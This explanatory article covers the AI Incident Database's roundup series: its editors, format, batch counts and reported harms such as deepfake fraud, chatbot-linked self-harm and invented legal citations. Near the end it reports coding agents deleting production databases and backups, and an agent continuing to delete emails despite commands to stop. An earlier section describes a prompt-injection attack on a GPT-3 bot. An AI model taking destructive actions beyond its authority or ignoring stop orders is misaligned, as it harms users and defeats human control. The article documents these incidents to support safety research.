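# The AI Incident Roundups of the AI Incident Database

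## What are the AI Incident Roundups, who writes them and how often do they appear?

The AI Incident Roundups are a series of posts on the AI Incident Database (AIID) blog. The database is a public collection of reported harms and near harms involving AI systems. Each post, or edition, lists the incidents that the database's editors added over the preceding one, two or three months, with the author's comments. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a tax-exempt organisation whose purpose is to look after the database, publishes the series. Twenty-eight editions appeared between September 2022 and November 2026.

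### The database behind the series

Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, began the work that became the database in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalled starting it because companies building AI kept repeating one another's mistakes, as there was no shared record of what had gone wrong. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, systematically record their failures and use them to improve safety.

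The first version was a spreadsheet. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, slides for a May 2026 workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, McGregor (2026) also revisited the choice of a name. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" were unsuitable because none covers intentional harm. This matters for the roundups because much of what they list is deliberate misuse, such as fraud with faked video.

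McGregor built the database with the help of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil-society groups. It opened to the public in November 2020, according to posts in its blog index. The Responsible AI Collaborative later took over running it. In March 2022, less than six months before the first roundup, the Collaborative was advertising for its founding staff.

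The AIID is modeled on aviation's safety records, but it uses "incident" to cover what aviation calls both accidents and incidents. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident is a case in which the risk of an accident rises sharply. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but if it burns crew members first, it is an accident. Aviation is an attractive model because deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*. Aviation has clear definitions, but computer scientists and philosophers still argue over what artificial intelligence is, so the AIID's editors work from a set of rules that grows as new cases come in.

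Those rules are now in their second published version. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an event that implicates an AI system in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Three words in that definition need some care:

- "Alleged" means that editors record what public sources claim, without ruling on whether every claim is true.
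- "Implicates" comes with a practical test: would this particular harm probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system? If so, the event stays out. The system need not be the only cause, or even the main one.
- "Near harm" requires that something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not.

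A hazard that has not yet hurt or nearly hurt anyone is an "issue" in the guide's terms, and it gets no incident number.

The guide also distinguishes incidents from reports. A report is a source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. Editors give each event, or linked group of events, an incident ID, which is a number with a short record attached. A second newspaper's story or a later lawsuit normally adds a report to an existing incident instead of creating a new one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the size of the collection as over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. By May 2026 McGregor's count of reports had reached 6,173. The roundups count IDs, so an event covered worldwide adds as much to their totals as one covered by a single local paper.

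### From a court filing to a line in a roundup

On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained AI-generated legal errors. The event became Incident 1558, which Atherton and McGregor use as an example several times in their guide. They finished this version of the guide after the record existed, so it describes the standard procedure rather than how editors handled this motion.

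The process starts when someone submits a source through a form on the website. The submitter enters the source's web address, title, author, publication date and full text, and says whether it describes an incident or an issue. If the event seems new, the submitter leaves the incident ID field blank.

An editor then searches the existing records for the same event, trying names, places, case titles and distinctive phrases, and decides whether the event meets the definition. Legal errors qualify only if the faulty material was used. For example, an invented citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft is normally a product error, but one in a motion before a court qualifies because it burdens the judge and the parties.

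Next the editor writes the record: a cautious title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for who developed the system, who deployed it, who was harmed and which systems were involved. The date should be that of the event, which here is the day of the filing. Editors use the date of a lawsuit or news story only when they cannot establish the date of the event. The tags pair specific names with general categories, such as "Sullivan & Cromwell LLP" with "Law firms", so that a researcher can find this case alongside similar ones. If nobody has disclosed which AI tool a firm used, editors must not guess at the developer, even if the firm's client list seems to offer a hint.

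Roundups include incidents by number. The *AI Incident Roundup* for May, June and July (Atherton, 2026) covered Incidents 1471 to 1618, including the motion. The motion appears in the full list with its title and date, and again by number, with 18 other IDs, under a heading for failures in legal, journalistic and other formal records. The edition came out on 11 August, four months after the filing. Titles can change afterwards. In the list, the firm "reportedly" filed the motion, but the model title in the guide leaves that word out.

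Four months is a short delay for the series. Incident 1476 in the same batch, a wrongful arrest in Maryland after a facial recognition lead, is dated June 2021. The February to April edition (AI Incident Database, 2026) includes a manipulated video from 2023 that used the footballer Luka Modrić. Recent incidents can also be delayed. Several agentic incidents, in which an AI system acted on files, accounts or other systems, occurred or drew further coverage in late July 2026. Editors processed them after the cutoff at Incident 1618, and Atherton deferred them to the next edition.

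### Three authors

Janet Schwartz wrote the first edition, which appeared on 12 September 2022 as "AI Incident Report for July and August 2022". Schwartz and Khoa Lam wrote the next nine together, up to July 2023. Schwartz alone wrote the editions for January and February 2024. Daniel Atherton has written all 16 since then, starting with the one for March 2024.

All three were editors of the database before the series changed hands. *Editor’s Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes their jobs as of May 2023. Lam, the senior editor, had been on the staff since May 2022 and first got to know the collection by building an interactive timeline of its incidents. Schwartz had joined the staff a month after Lam, with a background in information technology and, by Schwartz's own account, a layman's understanding of machine learning. Atherton was a volunteer who had been tracking and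 classifying incidents elsewhere and joined on the recommendation of Patrick Hall, now a member of the Collaborative's board.

The staff list has changed a good deal since then. The AI Incident Database's current "About" page lists Atherton as lead editor, a job that includes the roundups. Atherton holds a doctorate in English and also teaches at Georgetown University. The page lists Lam as a former data editor and Schwartz as a former operations and strategy consultant. Only Atherton and McGregor remain under the heading for people who process submissions and maintain the incidents.

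Atherton has also submitted the most new incidents, with 902 on the database's leaderboard, compared with 156 from anonymous submitters and 93 from Lam. The person who summarises each batch has therefore found and submitted much of what is in it. If Atherton searches one country's press more closely, a cluster of incidents from that country can appear in the roundup a few weeks later.

### Rhythm and batch sizes

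The series began as a monthly one and has slowed down twice.

| Posted | Editions | Months covered by each | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to July 2023 | 10 | One (two in the first and the last) | Schwartz, then Schwartz and Lam |
| 19 July 2023 to 7 February 2024 | None | – | – |
| February to August 2024 | 7 | One | Schwartz (2), Atherton (5) |
| October 2024 to August 2025 | 6 | Two | Atherton |
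| November 2025 to November 2026 | 5 | Three | Atherton |

The break lasted almost seven months, from the last joint edition on 18 July 2023 to 8 February 2024, and no edition's title covers July to December 2023. The rest of the blog also paused, with no post of any kind in its index between 19 July 2023 and 9 January 2024.

None of the database's posts on its staff, funding or history explains the break or the later moves to two-month and then three-month roundups. A shortage of people could explain them. Lam's name doesn't appear in the series after the break, and there are fewer editors now than in 2023. McGregor (2026) wrote in *Funding the AIID* of years on a tight budget. Twelve days after the roundups resumed, the Collaborative announced a partnership with the Digital Safety Research Institute, which now gives the database substantial support. Any link between these facts and the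 publication dates is a guess.

Longer intervals produce bigger batches, so the monthly rate is the better figure to compare. The table lists seven editions from July 2024 onward.

| Months covered | Incident IDs | Batch | IDs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 740–759 | 20 | 20 |
| August and September 2024 | 760–806 | 47 | 24 |
| June and July 2025 | 1091–1152 | 62 | 31 |
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 |
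| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |

Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2024) for July had 20 IDs, and the edition two years later had 148, more than seven times as many. The monthly rate grew only about two and a half times, because the later edition covered more months. If editors used every number from 807 to 1090, the four editions between October 2024 and May 2025 averaged roughly 35 IDs a month, and the rate dipped slightly in June and July 2025. It then hardly changed for three quarters, including August to October (101 IDs in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025)) and November to January (108 IDs in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026)), before jumping in the summer of 2026. These rates measure how quickly editors created records, and Atherton attributes part of that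 summer's batch to work on older reporting.

The total given in an edition does not always match its list. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2024) for August and September gives 46 new IDs in its opening, but lists 760 to 806, which makes 47. The opening of the June and July 2025 edition gives "over sixty" instead of the exact total, 62. Editions can also change after publication. Atherton updated the August to October 2025 edition in March 2026, four months after posting it.

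The most recent edition, covering August, September and October 2026, appeared on 6 November. It is probably the largest so far. By mid-November, the home page of the AI Incident Database showed an Incident 1828, 210 numbers past the previous cutoff. Some of those numbers belong to November, but the new edition would fall below the summer edition's 148 only if more than 60 of them did.

### How the series reaches readers

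The roundups began as both a newsletter and a blog series. McGregor (2022) introduced them as a "Monthly eNewsletter" in *AI Incident Database System Updates and Recent Developments*, a message to the database's mailing list that linked to the October edition on the blog. McGregor's *AI Incident Database Updates* (2023), another message, pointed subscribers to the December and January editions.

Readers who signed up for major updates could get the newsletter by email. Schwartz (2023) wrote in *User Story Spotlight* that it was meant to tell them which incidents had emerged in the past month, which new reports updated older incidents, and which reports editors had added altogether. The first aim doesn't quite fit how the roundups work, because each batch covers the incident IDs that editors created in a period, whenever the events took place. Even the small batch of July 2024 includes an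 incident from February 2021.

Schwartz described both the newsletter and a set of automatic alerts for people who did not want to wait for a summary. Subscribers could follow an incident to hear of new reports about it, follow a company or other named party to hear of new incidents involving it, or choose the "firehose", which notified them of every new incident as soon as it entered the database. Schwartz intended some of these alerts for public relations staff and AI developers, and the firehose for researchers and policy people.

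Atherton still called the July 2024 edition a month-in-review newsletter, and ended it by asking readers to share it on LinkedIn, Twitter and Facebook. When the roundups began covering two months at a time, the description changed to "review newsletter". The home page also shows the date and opening lines of the latest roundup. McGregor has published traffic figures for the website as a whole, but none for the roundups.

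## What does an edition contain, and how has its form changed?

The amount of explanation around the list of new incident IDs has varied a lot. The first edition had almost none. Later in 2022, Schwartz and Lam explained a handful of incidents by answering a fixed set of questions. In 2024 and 2025, Atherton wrote essays on groups of incidents. By the summer of 2026, he had cut these back to one-line descriptions of the groups, with a count for each.

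### Titles under headings

*Informe de incidentes de IA de julio y agosto de 2022* (Schwartz, 2022), the Spanish version of the first edition, begins with seven events from those two months in date order. They include a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger in Russia and a Meta chatbot that made antisemitic comments. A list of 80 titles without descriptions follows, under nine headings such as injuries, autonomous vehicles, policing and censorship.

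Schwartz introduced the longer list as incidents from before July that were new to the database. But it also includes all seven of the summer's events, so adding the two lists together gives 87 incidents instead of 80. The highest-numbered incident, 323, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car, also appears among the new incidents in the next edition. These early lists are a good guide to what editors were adding, but their totals need to be checked for duplicates.

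### Four questions about each incident

From September 2022, editions covered a few recent incidents, explaining for each what happened, how the AI works, how it caused harm and who was involved. In *AI Incident Roundup for September 2022*, Schwartz and Lam (2022) covered four incidents this way and promised readers a five-minute read.

Incident 352 shows why the questions were useful. Remoteli.io had a Twitter bot that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The bot sent the model users' tweets in the same text as the developer's instruction about how to reply, and GPT-3 could not reliably distinguish that instruction from one in a tweet. Users got the bot to write whatever they liked by telling it to ignore the developer's instruction, a technique called prompt injection. The bot made a threat, although Schwartz and Lam noted that most of the results were closer to jokes.

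Their answer to the last question is odder. It names OpenAI and Stephan de Vries as developers, de Vries as the deployer, and the developer again as the harmed party. It doesn't mention the people who hijacked the bot, because the standard sentence covers only developers, deployers and those harmed.

The same sentence is misleading in Incident 350, in which a Serve Robotics delivery robot rolled through a crime scene. A human operator had taken control remotely and decided to cross the police tape. Schwartz and Lam explained this but still ended by writing that the company's AI system had harmed police investigators, so someone who cited only that line would blame the software for the operator's decision.

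A month later, the word "harmed" also needed explaining. In Incident 377, the moderation model of the Chinese social network Weibo could not keep up with users who avoided censorship by using misspellings and words that sound alike. The template again required a harmed party, so Schwartz and Lam named Weibo and the Chinese government, although the failure had benefited Chinese citizens, who could now discuss subjects such as government corruption.

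In a note under the entry, the editors explained that recording a harm to someone does not mean that the wider community has a duty to prevent it. They took no position on whether this failure should happen again. They include any event that meets their definition, and gave as another example Incident 13, in which researchers easily fooled models meant to detect toxic language. "Harm" in the database thus includes a system's failure to do what its owner wanted, even if the owner wanted to censor people. The AI harms counted in a roundup are therefore not necessarily all wrongs that somebody ought to put right.

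Two other features of these editions helped readers follow a story. A table listed new reports on older incidents, such as one on Michigan's $20 million settlement over an unemployment-benefits algorithm that had falsely accused thousands of people of fraud. By October the editions also included a piece called "From the Archives", in which Schwartz compared the Weibo case, where people had got around a system that served the state, with older cases where systems had invaded people's privacy, as when an Amazon Echo sent a couple's conversation to one of the husband's employees.

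The archive piece was the first real commentary in the series. Commentary then moved to the top of the roundups. On the AI Incident Database's blog index, editions from March 2023 open with a section called "Trending in the AIID".

### Essays, and then theory

By the August and September 2024 edition, the roundup had dropped the questions and the table of new reports. Atherton instead wrote four short essays, on political disinformation, sexual and other deepfakes made without consent, failures in companies and courts, and fraud. A full list of incident IDs followed, with a title and date for each. This format was more complete than the 2022 one because it named every new incident. But it no longer explained how each system worked or had a regular place for lawsuits and settlements in older cases.

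The 2024 essays mostly retold incidents one after another, but a year later Atherton was using the essays to make arguments. The June and July 2025 edition compares Incident 1146, in which the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, with six incidents involving AI-generated media about Burkina Faso's military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré. Grok's posts got sustained press coverage and a quick response from the platform, while the Burkina Faso material circulated with little outside scrutiny. Atherton concluded that press coverage makes some harms look exceptional and others minor, whatever their actual importance.

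Atherton then turned to Guy Debord, the French writer who argued in *The Society of the Spectacle* (1967) that images have come between people and their own lives. On Atherton's reading, the spectacle determines what the public can recognise as real, and editing incident reports is a small way of resisting it. The comparison between Grok and Burkina Faso is the stronger part of this argument. It could be tested roughly by counting the reports filed under each incident, though Atherton gives no such figures. Debord adds little to the argument, because the passage Atherton quotes is about spectators who lose touch with their own desires and applies only loosely to which harms reach the news.

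Theory has its largest part in the edition for August to October 2025. Atherton described it as an open test of whether ideas from literary and cultural criticism could help with incident work. Each of seven themes has a summary for readers who want the essentials, a "reflective analysis" and a list of related IDs. All but one of the analyses draw on a particular thinker:

- Jacques Ellul, the French sociologist who wrote about society's drive for efficiency, appears in the section on data leaks and software bugs.
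- Roland Barthes's idea that myth steals language and gives it a new purpose is applied to workplace tools that attackers turn against their users.
- Maurice Merleau-Ponty's account of how perception and action fit together helps Atherton discuss internet-connected beds that overheated during an Amazon cloud outage.
- Fredric Jameson appears in the section on political propaganda, and Anis Bawarshi, a scholar of writing, in the one on invented legal citations.

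The section on chatbots and self-harm is a good test of the method because its summary is careful. In it, Atherton writes that families and legal complaints describe harmful role-play or conversations about suicide before deaths and serious injuries, but that causation is not always established. The analysis then uses Lauren Berlant's *Cruel Optimism* (2011), which is about attachments to things that hinder a person's flourishing. Atherton argues that in these conversations the comfort of being heard is "inseparable" from what reproduces the distress.

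This offers a reason why a person might keep returning to a chatbot that makes them feel worse, which the summary does not. It also leads Atherton to criticise how OpenAI presented its own figures. OpenAI had estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that recent updates had led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that broke its standards in several areas of mental health. Atherton objects that such figures make harm look like a rare error, when it may come from building systems to simulate care and keep people engaged. If that is right, correcting individual replies would leave much of the danger in place.

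But nothing in the section supports a word as strong as "inseparable." The incidents are in the database because something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often people felt heard by a chatbot and got better. Berlant's book predates these chatbots, so it is not evidence about them. OpenAI's reported improvement counts slightly against the claim, since it suggests that a chatbot can keep talking to distressed people while giving fewer bad answers. It measures the replies, though, and doesn't measure how users fared afterwards. The 0.05% is the share of messages that show signs of distress, not an error rate. Someone citing this edition can use the summary for what sources reported, but should present the analysis as Atherton's interpretation.

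In the lists of related IDs, ten of the 101 incidents appear under two themes and 20 appear under none. Five of those 20 have the word "deepfake" in their titles, so the list in the deepfake section undercounts deepfake incidents. Incident 1204, a murder-suicide in Connecticut in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced the killer's delusions, is in the summary on chatbots but missing from the list below it.

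### Counted groups

The edition for February to April 2026 still had long prose passages that covered scams country by country. In the May to July edition, Atherton replaced these passages with ten groups of incidents, each with a count, a list of IDs and a one-line description. A few paragraphs before the groups explain how the batch was assembled.

Each of the 148 incident IDs appears exactly once, so the counts are easy to check and cite. However, an incident that fits two groups is listed in only one. Incident 1518, a fake medical advertisement that used the likeness of a journalist at Kosovo's public broadcaster, is under scams, apart from most of the other Kosovo cases. Incident 1591, in which an AI-generated video allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide, is in the chatbot group, although no chatbot appears in its title. Citations should therefore use a group's full name, since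 the chatbot group's name also covers self-harm and violence. Atherton describes the groups as editorial, and they are separate from the database's formal classifications.

The November 2026 edition still opens with the heading "Patterns in This Batch", which the AI Incident Database's home page shows above the first words of the text. The summer edition introduced that heading along with the counted groups, so the November edition probably keeps the groups too.

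### "Reportedly", "purportedly" and "allegedly"

The titles in recent lists are cautious, and use three qualifiers that usually have different meanings. "Purportedly" tends to mean that nobody has confirmed that AI made the material, "reportedly" that the account of the event comes from the press or another source, and "allegedly" that someone is making an accusation. In the title of Incident 1246, "purportedly" applies to whether AI generated the deepfake, and "reportedly" to whether it was used to impersonate two executives of the Norwegian bank DNB in a video meeting.

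Such caution was much less common in 2024. Of the 47 titles in the August and September 2024 list, 11 contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". In the August to October 2025 list, 100 of 101 titles contain one of the three words or a close relative such as "alleged". The exception is Incident 1252, in which two judges admitted that AI tools had produced errors in their court documents.

Editors seem to have applied the practice to old records too. Incident 37, about an experimental Amazon hiring tool that ranked women lower, now has "allegedly" in its title on the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page.

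Nearly every title carries a hedge, so the hedge gives little indication of how good the evidence is. The US consumer finance regulator fined the savings app Hello Digit $2.7 million over overdrafts, yet the title still uses "reportedly" for the regulator's finding. Some titles from the summer of 2026 are more informative. Two about lawyers whom judges had sanctioned call the faulty citations "court-identified", so the reader knows who established the error. For other incidents, a writer should keep the hedge and open the record to see whether the claim comes from a court, a company or a single news story.

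### One ID for many events

Incident 1118 covers North Korean IT workers who allegedly used AI to get jobs at Western companies under false identities. They generated CVs, altered profile photographs and used chatbots during interviews. Once hired, they allegedly sent their wages home in breach of sanctions, stole login details or installed malware. Public estimates suggest that thousands of people were involved. Atherton called the entry a "cluster-level record" and kept it as one entry because the scheme was slow-moving and kept changing, but said editors could split it as details emerged. A related case, in which attackers used deepfakes of executives in a Zoom call to target an employee, was already listed separately as Incident 1117.

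By contrast, the editors gave the Burkina Faso material six IDs. A single ID can therefore cover anything from one doctored photograph to a campaign with thousands of participants.

Incident 1236, the Quantum AI investment scam, falls somewhere in between. The scam used faked celebrity endorsements and imitation news sites in many countries, and in 2025 Atherton was turning its record into a central one to link the scattered reports. But a fake video of the Irish presidential candidate Heather Humphreys kept its own ID, 1207, even though Atherton identified it as part of the same scam. When a deepfake of Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, promoted Quantum AI in June 2026, editors gave it a new ID, 1549. A writer who cites only 1236 could therefore miss the other two cases, though it would be wrong to count the three IDs as three separate schemes.

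Dates are a problem for such records too. The list gives 1 January 2020 for the Quantum AI scam, which press reports say began "around 2020", and "2021-01-01 to the present" for the North Korean workers. In both cases 1 January looks like a placeholder for an unknown day, so it should not be cited as the actual date.

### Revision after publication

The August to October 2025 edition gives the date of its March 2026 update but does not list the changes, so readers cannot tell whether Atherton wrote a given sentence in November or in March. This matters most for the interpretive passages, since someone may have quoted an earlier wording.

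Editors may also revise incident titles later, as Atherton warned in the summer 2026 edition, so an edition's list can differ from the live record without either being wrong. The safest citation gives the incident ID, the edition and the date the writer read it. A saved copy of the page is also useful if Atherton has updated the edition.

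## What have the roundups reported about deepfakes, chatbots and other harms?

Deepfakes have grown from one of the smallest subjects in the roundups to one of the largest. In the first edition, Schwartz listed two incidents under deepfakes and 15 under autonomous vehicles. In one deepfake incident, a man in Japan used deepfake technology to undo the pixelation in pornographic films. In the other, users of the forum 4chan made fake pornography of celebrities with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

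By July 2024, six of the 20 new incident IDs involved deepfakes. Atherton counted the incidents by theme for two 2026 editions, and scams were the largest group in both. Most of these scams use faked video, images or voices.

| Editorial grouping | February to April 2026 | May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political manipulation | 16 | 25 |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 10 | 19 |
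| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Sexual images | 11 | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Chatbots | 9 | 11 |
| Agentic failures | 7 | 11, including cybersecurity |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | Merged with agentic failures |
| Policing and institutional decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Gambling and profiling | 3 | No separate group |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | No separate group | 5 |
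| **Total** | **109** | **148** |

Atherton changed the groupings between the two editions, merging agentic failures with cybersecurity in the summer, so the 11 incidents in that group should be compared with 12 in the spring, not seven. The total number of incidents grew by about a third. Incidents involving formal records nearly doubled and those involving physical systems more than doubled, while scams fell slightly as a share of the total, from 20% to 18%. Some of these changes reflect where editors looked. For example, 14 of the summer's 25 political incidents come from Kosovo, whose press Atherton had searched deliberately.

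### How deepfake fraud works

In the edition of February 2026, Atherton wrote that deepfake-enabled fraud is "now a default business model". The scheme behind most of the cases has four steps:

1. The scammers choose someone their targets are likely to trust, such as a news presenter, a finance minister or a doctor, and make a video in which that person appears to recommend an investment or a product.
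2. They spread the video on social networks, often as a paid advertisement. The network's advertising system then finds people who are likely to respond, as it would for any advertiser. Atherton's example is Incident 1268, in which Meta's automated advertising systems reportedly enabled fraud on a large scale.
3. People who respond fill in a contact form or start a chat, sometimes after passing through an imitation news site.
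4. The scammers persuade them to transfer money.

A scam video only has to convince viewers until they act on it. Scammers can make many versions cheaply and keep the ones that attract the most clicks and messages. Atherton therefore describes deepfakes as the front end of a larger fraud operation. If that is right, deleting one video achieves little while the advertising account, website and payment channel still work.

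In Sweden, 5,000 people reportedly lost a total of 500 million kronor, an average of 100,000 kronor each, to deepfake investment advertisements. An Ottawa couple reportedly lost CA$177,023 to a scam that used a fake Elon Musk. A fake Jason Momoa, the American actor, courted a British widow, who reportedly lost $600,000.

Unlike Musk, many of the people impersonated are known mainly in one country. In Albania, a Facebook video reportedly used the likenesses of the emergency physician Skënder Brataj and the journalist Blendi Fevziu to sell a "miracle" cream. Atherton argues that scammers can reuse the same scheme across countries by impersonating people trusted in each one, so much of the evidence is in local news and fact-checks in languages other than English.

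People who believe fake doctors in online advertisements may make worse decisions about their health as well as lose money. Guy's and St Thomas', a hospital trust in London, warned about videos in which its clinicians appeared to endorse weight-loss patches. Other advertisements promoted false treatments for high blood pressure and short-sightedness.

Other scams don't rely on public figures. In the summer 2026 batch, scammers reportedly cloned a daughter's voice for a fake kidnapping call to a mother in the San Francisco Bay Area. Others sent a Florida family an AI-generated image of their missing dog and asked for money to pay a vet.

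These cases offer some evidence for the claim about a default business model. About a quarter of the 108 titles in the February 2026 edition concern scams, and the same scheme recurs from Thailand to Malta with different faces, as in the Quantum AI scam. The summer batch also suggests that some of the scams are organised. One network reportedly ran investment scams across 15,500 web domains and used cloaking, which shows a harmless page to some visitors and the scam to others. Scam networks that used a purportedly AI-powered platform called 007TG were linked to $75 million in proceeds.

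But "default" implies a comparison with other kinds of fraud, and the database includes only cases that involve AI, so the roundups cannot show that deepfakes have become the usual way to defraud people. "Now" is also a little misleading, since the Ottawa case dates from October 2023. The cases do support the narrower claim that deepfake fraud has become a routine that scammers can repeat with a new face and a new audience.

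### Political fakes

Some political fakes rely on networks of accounts or sets of videos rather than one shocking viral video. Before an election in Bulgaria, a network of allegedly fake Facebook profiles amplified posts by the party There Is Such a People, using purportedly AI-generated profile pictures to look like real people. In Kosovo, one set of purportedly AI-generated airport videos showed diaspora voters arriving to support the politician Albin Kurti, and another set showed them opposing him.

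AI systems also sometimes mislabel authentic material. During the Iran war, the chatbot Grok reportedly classified a real video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as a deepfake. Grok and Google's Gemini also reportedly misidentified a genuine photograph of a graveyard, taken after a strike on an Iranian school, as a picture of an unrelated disaster. Editors grouped both incidents with the fakes, although the false information was in the chatbots' answers.

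### Sexual images

Synthetic sexual images are a separate harm because they need not deceive anyone. Pupils may know that an image of a classmate is fake and still use it to humiliate her. Atherton similarly argues in the spring 2026 edition that whether an image is authentic can matter less than the damage done by making and sharing it.

Atherton surveyed deepfakes and child safety before taking over the series. The AI Incident Database's *Blog* index dates the survey to January 2024, three months before Atherton's first roundup.

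The February 2026 edition lists seven incidents connected with schools. In the largest, someone reportedly made sexual images of at least 400 minors at a school in Zacatecas, Mexico, and sold them online. Others took place in Louisiana, New Hampshire, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Florida and Malaysia. The accused are not always pupils. Later batches include a former teacher in New Orleans and a teacher in Queensland who allegedly made such images of students.

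Atherton writes that the images spread permanently and that institutions often respond too slowly for the victims. Incident 1329 shows how little time institutions can have to respond. Users of the social network X asked Grok in public replies to sexualise photographs, and it reportedly posted the resulting images of adults and minors on X. A single request therefore both made and published an image, whereas someone who makes an image with a separate app still has to decide to publish it.

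Two men in the United States face allegations under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent. A man in Ohio has pleaded guilty in a case where prosecutors alleged he used AI to make and distribute such images, including some of children.

### Chatbots: from offensive replies to alleged help with violence

The first edition had no heading for chatbots. Schwartz listed antisemitic comments by Meta's BlenderBot 3 under bias, and listed an incident in which the chatbot called a Dutch politician a terrorist under "other incidents". The problem in both cases was the text itself, so anyone who read BlenderBot's replies could judge them. The only other entry about a chatbot concerned people who were abusive to their companions on the app Replika.

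Incident 1106, from the June and July 2025 batch, concerns chatbots that allegedly reinforced users' delusions. This can happen gradually over a long conversation in which no single reply looks alarming. Self-harm became a theme of the next edition, whose batch includes Incident 1192.

Atherton's caution in that edition that causality is not always established also applies to most of the later cases. In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, the plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced and romanticised a Colorado man's suicidal thoughts before his death in November 2025. In Incident 1783, a newer record on the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page, the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking and failed to intervene when he expressed intent. Chat logs alone cannot establish whether a person would have lived if the chatbot had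 replied differently.

Not every incident in the chatbot group involved a death, and some were much milder. In one of the nine from the spring, the Australian supermarket Woolworths' telephone assistant reportedly told callers stories about an angry mother. In another, a user who spent more than 20 hours a week with a customised ChatGPT "boyfriend" described intense grief whenever its context window, the text it could take into account, was reset.

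In the summer of 2026, Atherton added "violence" to the group's name. The best-known case is Incident 1487, about an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. According to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page, victims' families and attorneys alleged in 2026 that the accused had used ChatGPT beforehand to discuss mass shootings, firearms and activity on campus. The accused has pleaded not guilty. Editors have filed 46 reports under this ID, but the number of reports does not prove the allegation.

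The batch also includes a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, in which three pupils were injured, and an attempted stabbing at a police station in Tira, Israel. Incident 1691, which appeared on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page in September 2026, concerns a knife attack on three five-year-old boys in Zürich in October 2024. A Swiss news outlet reported that, according to the indictment, the attacker planned the attack in detail and used ChatGPT. An indictment carries more weight than a newly filed civil complaint because it follows a criminal investigation, but its allegations still have to be proven in court.

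These cases are hard to judge by the database's test of whether the harm would have happened anyway. Someone planning an attack might have found the same information through an ordinary search, so a record that they consulted ChatGPT doesn't by itself show that it made a difference. The evidence is stronger if the chatbot gave unusual help or encouraged the person.

Incident 1375 involves a different kind of allegation, that OpenAI did not alert Canadian police after its systems flagged violent chats before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. This complaint could be justified even if the chatbot had no influence on the attacker.

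The roundups include few court findings about a chatbot's influence. One is in Incident 1449, a business dispute in which a Delaware court found that the games company Krafton had followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations in a campaign that wrongfully removed executives of its studio Unknown Worlds. Atherton put this case under institutional decisions, so the chatbot count leaves it out.

### Invented sources, robotaxis and facial recognition

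Invented citations are easier to verify, because a judge can look up a case and find that it does not exist. The mistakes extend beyond small law firms and general-purpose chatbots. Britain's Crown Prosecution Service reportedly filed false citations in two extradition appeals, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, a tool made for legal work, reportedly generated false quotations. A company-law tribunal in India reportedly relied on precedents that an AI system had invented, which is more serious because an error in a ruling can affect who wins.

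Government and corporate documents have had the same problem. South Africa's draft national AI policy reportedly contained fictitious references, as did a white paper from the country's home affairs department. A KPMG report in the summer batch allegedly contained invented citations and inaccurate case studies of AI agents.

Vehicles were already a large subject in the first roundup in 2022, when 10 of the 15 vehicle incidents involved Tesla, mostly its driver-assistance features, which require a human driver to supervise. In the summer of 2026, 11 of the 18 incidents involving physical systems concerned robotaxis, seven of them operated by Waymo. Some robotaxis failed to cope with unusual situations. One Waymo car reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and another drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway.

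The roundups have included wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors since the first edition, which covered cases from New Jersey and New York. In a more recent case, police arrested a Tennessee woman over a fraud in North Dakota after a purported facial recognition error, and she reportedly spent months in jail. The harm also depends on what the police do with a match, since a false match need not lead to an arrest if an officer checks and rejects it.

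Schwartz's 2022 list included cases in which licence-plate readers' misreadings and outdated records led police to hold innocent people at gunpoint. Two incidents on the AI Incident Database home page in September 2026 instead concern officers who used such systems to track women they knew, and greater accuracy would only have made that tracking more effective.

### Agents with access to live systems

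In the spring 2026 edition, Atherton gave agentic failures their own group for the first time in that year's roundups. In Incident 1469, a coding agent in the software tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reportedly deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS. The agent had been working in the staging environment, where developers test changes before making them to the live system.

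Other agents reportedly did similar damage during ordinary jobs:

- Claude Code deleted the live infrastructure and database of the education site DataTalks.Club, along with the snapshots from which its owners might have restored them.
- Google's Antigravity deleted a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear a project's temporary files.
- An agent called OpenClaw tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop.

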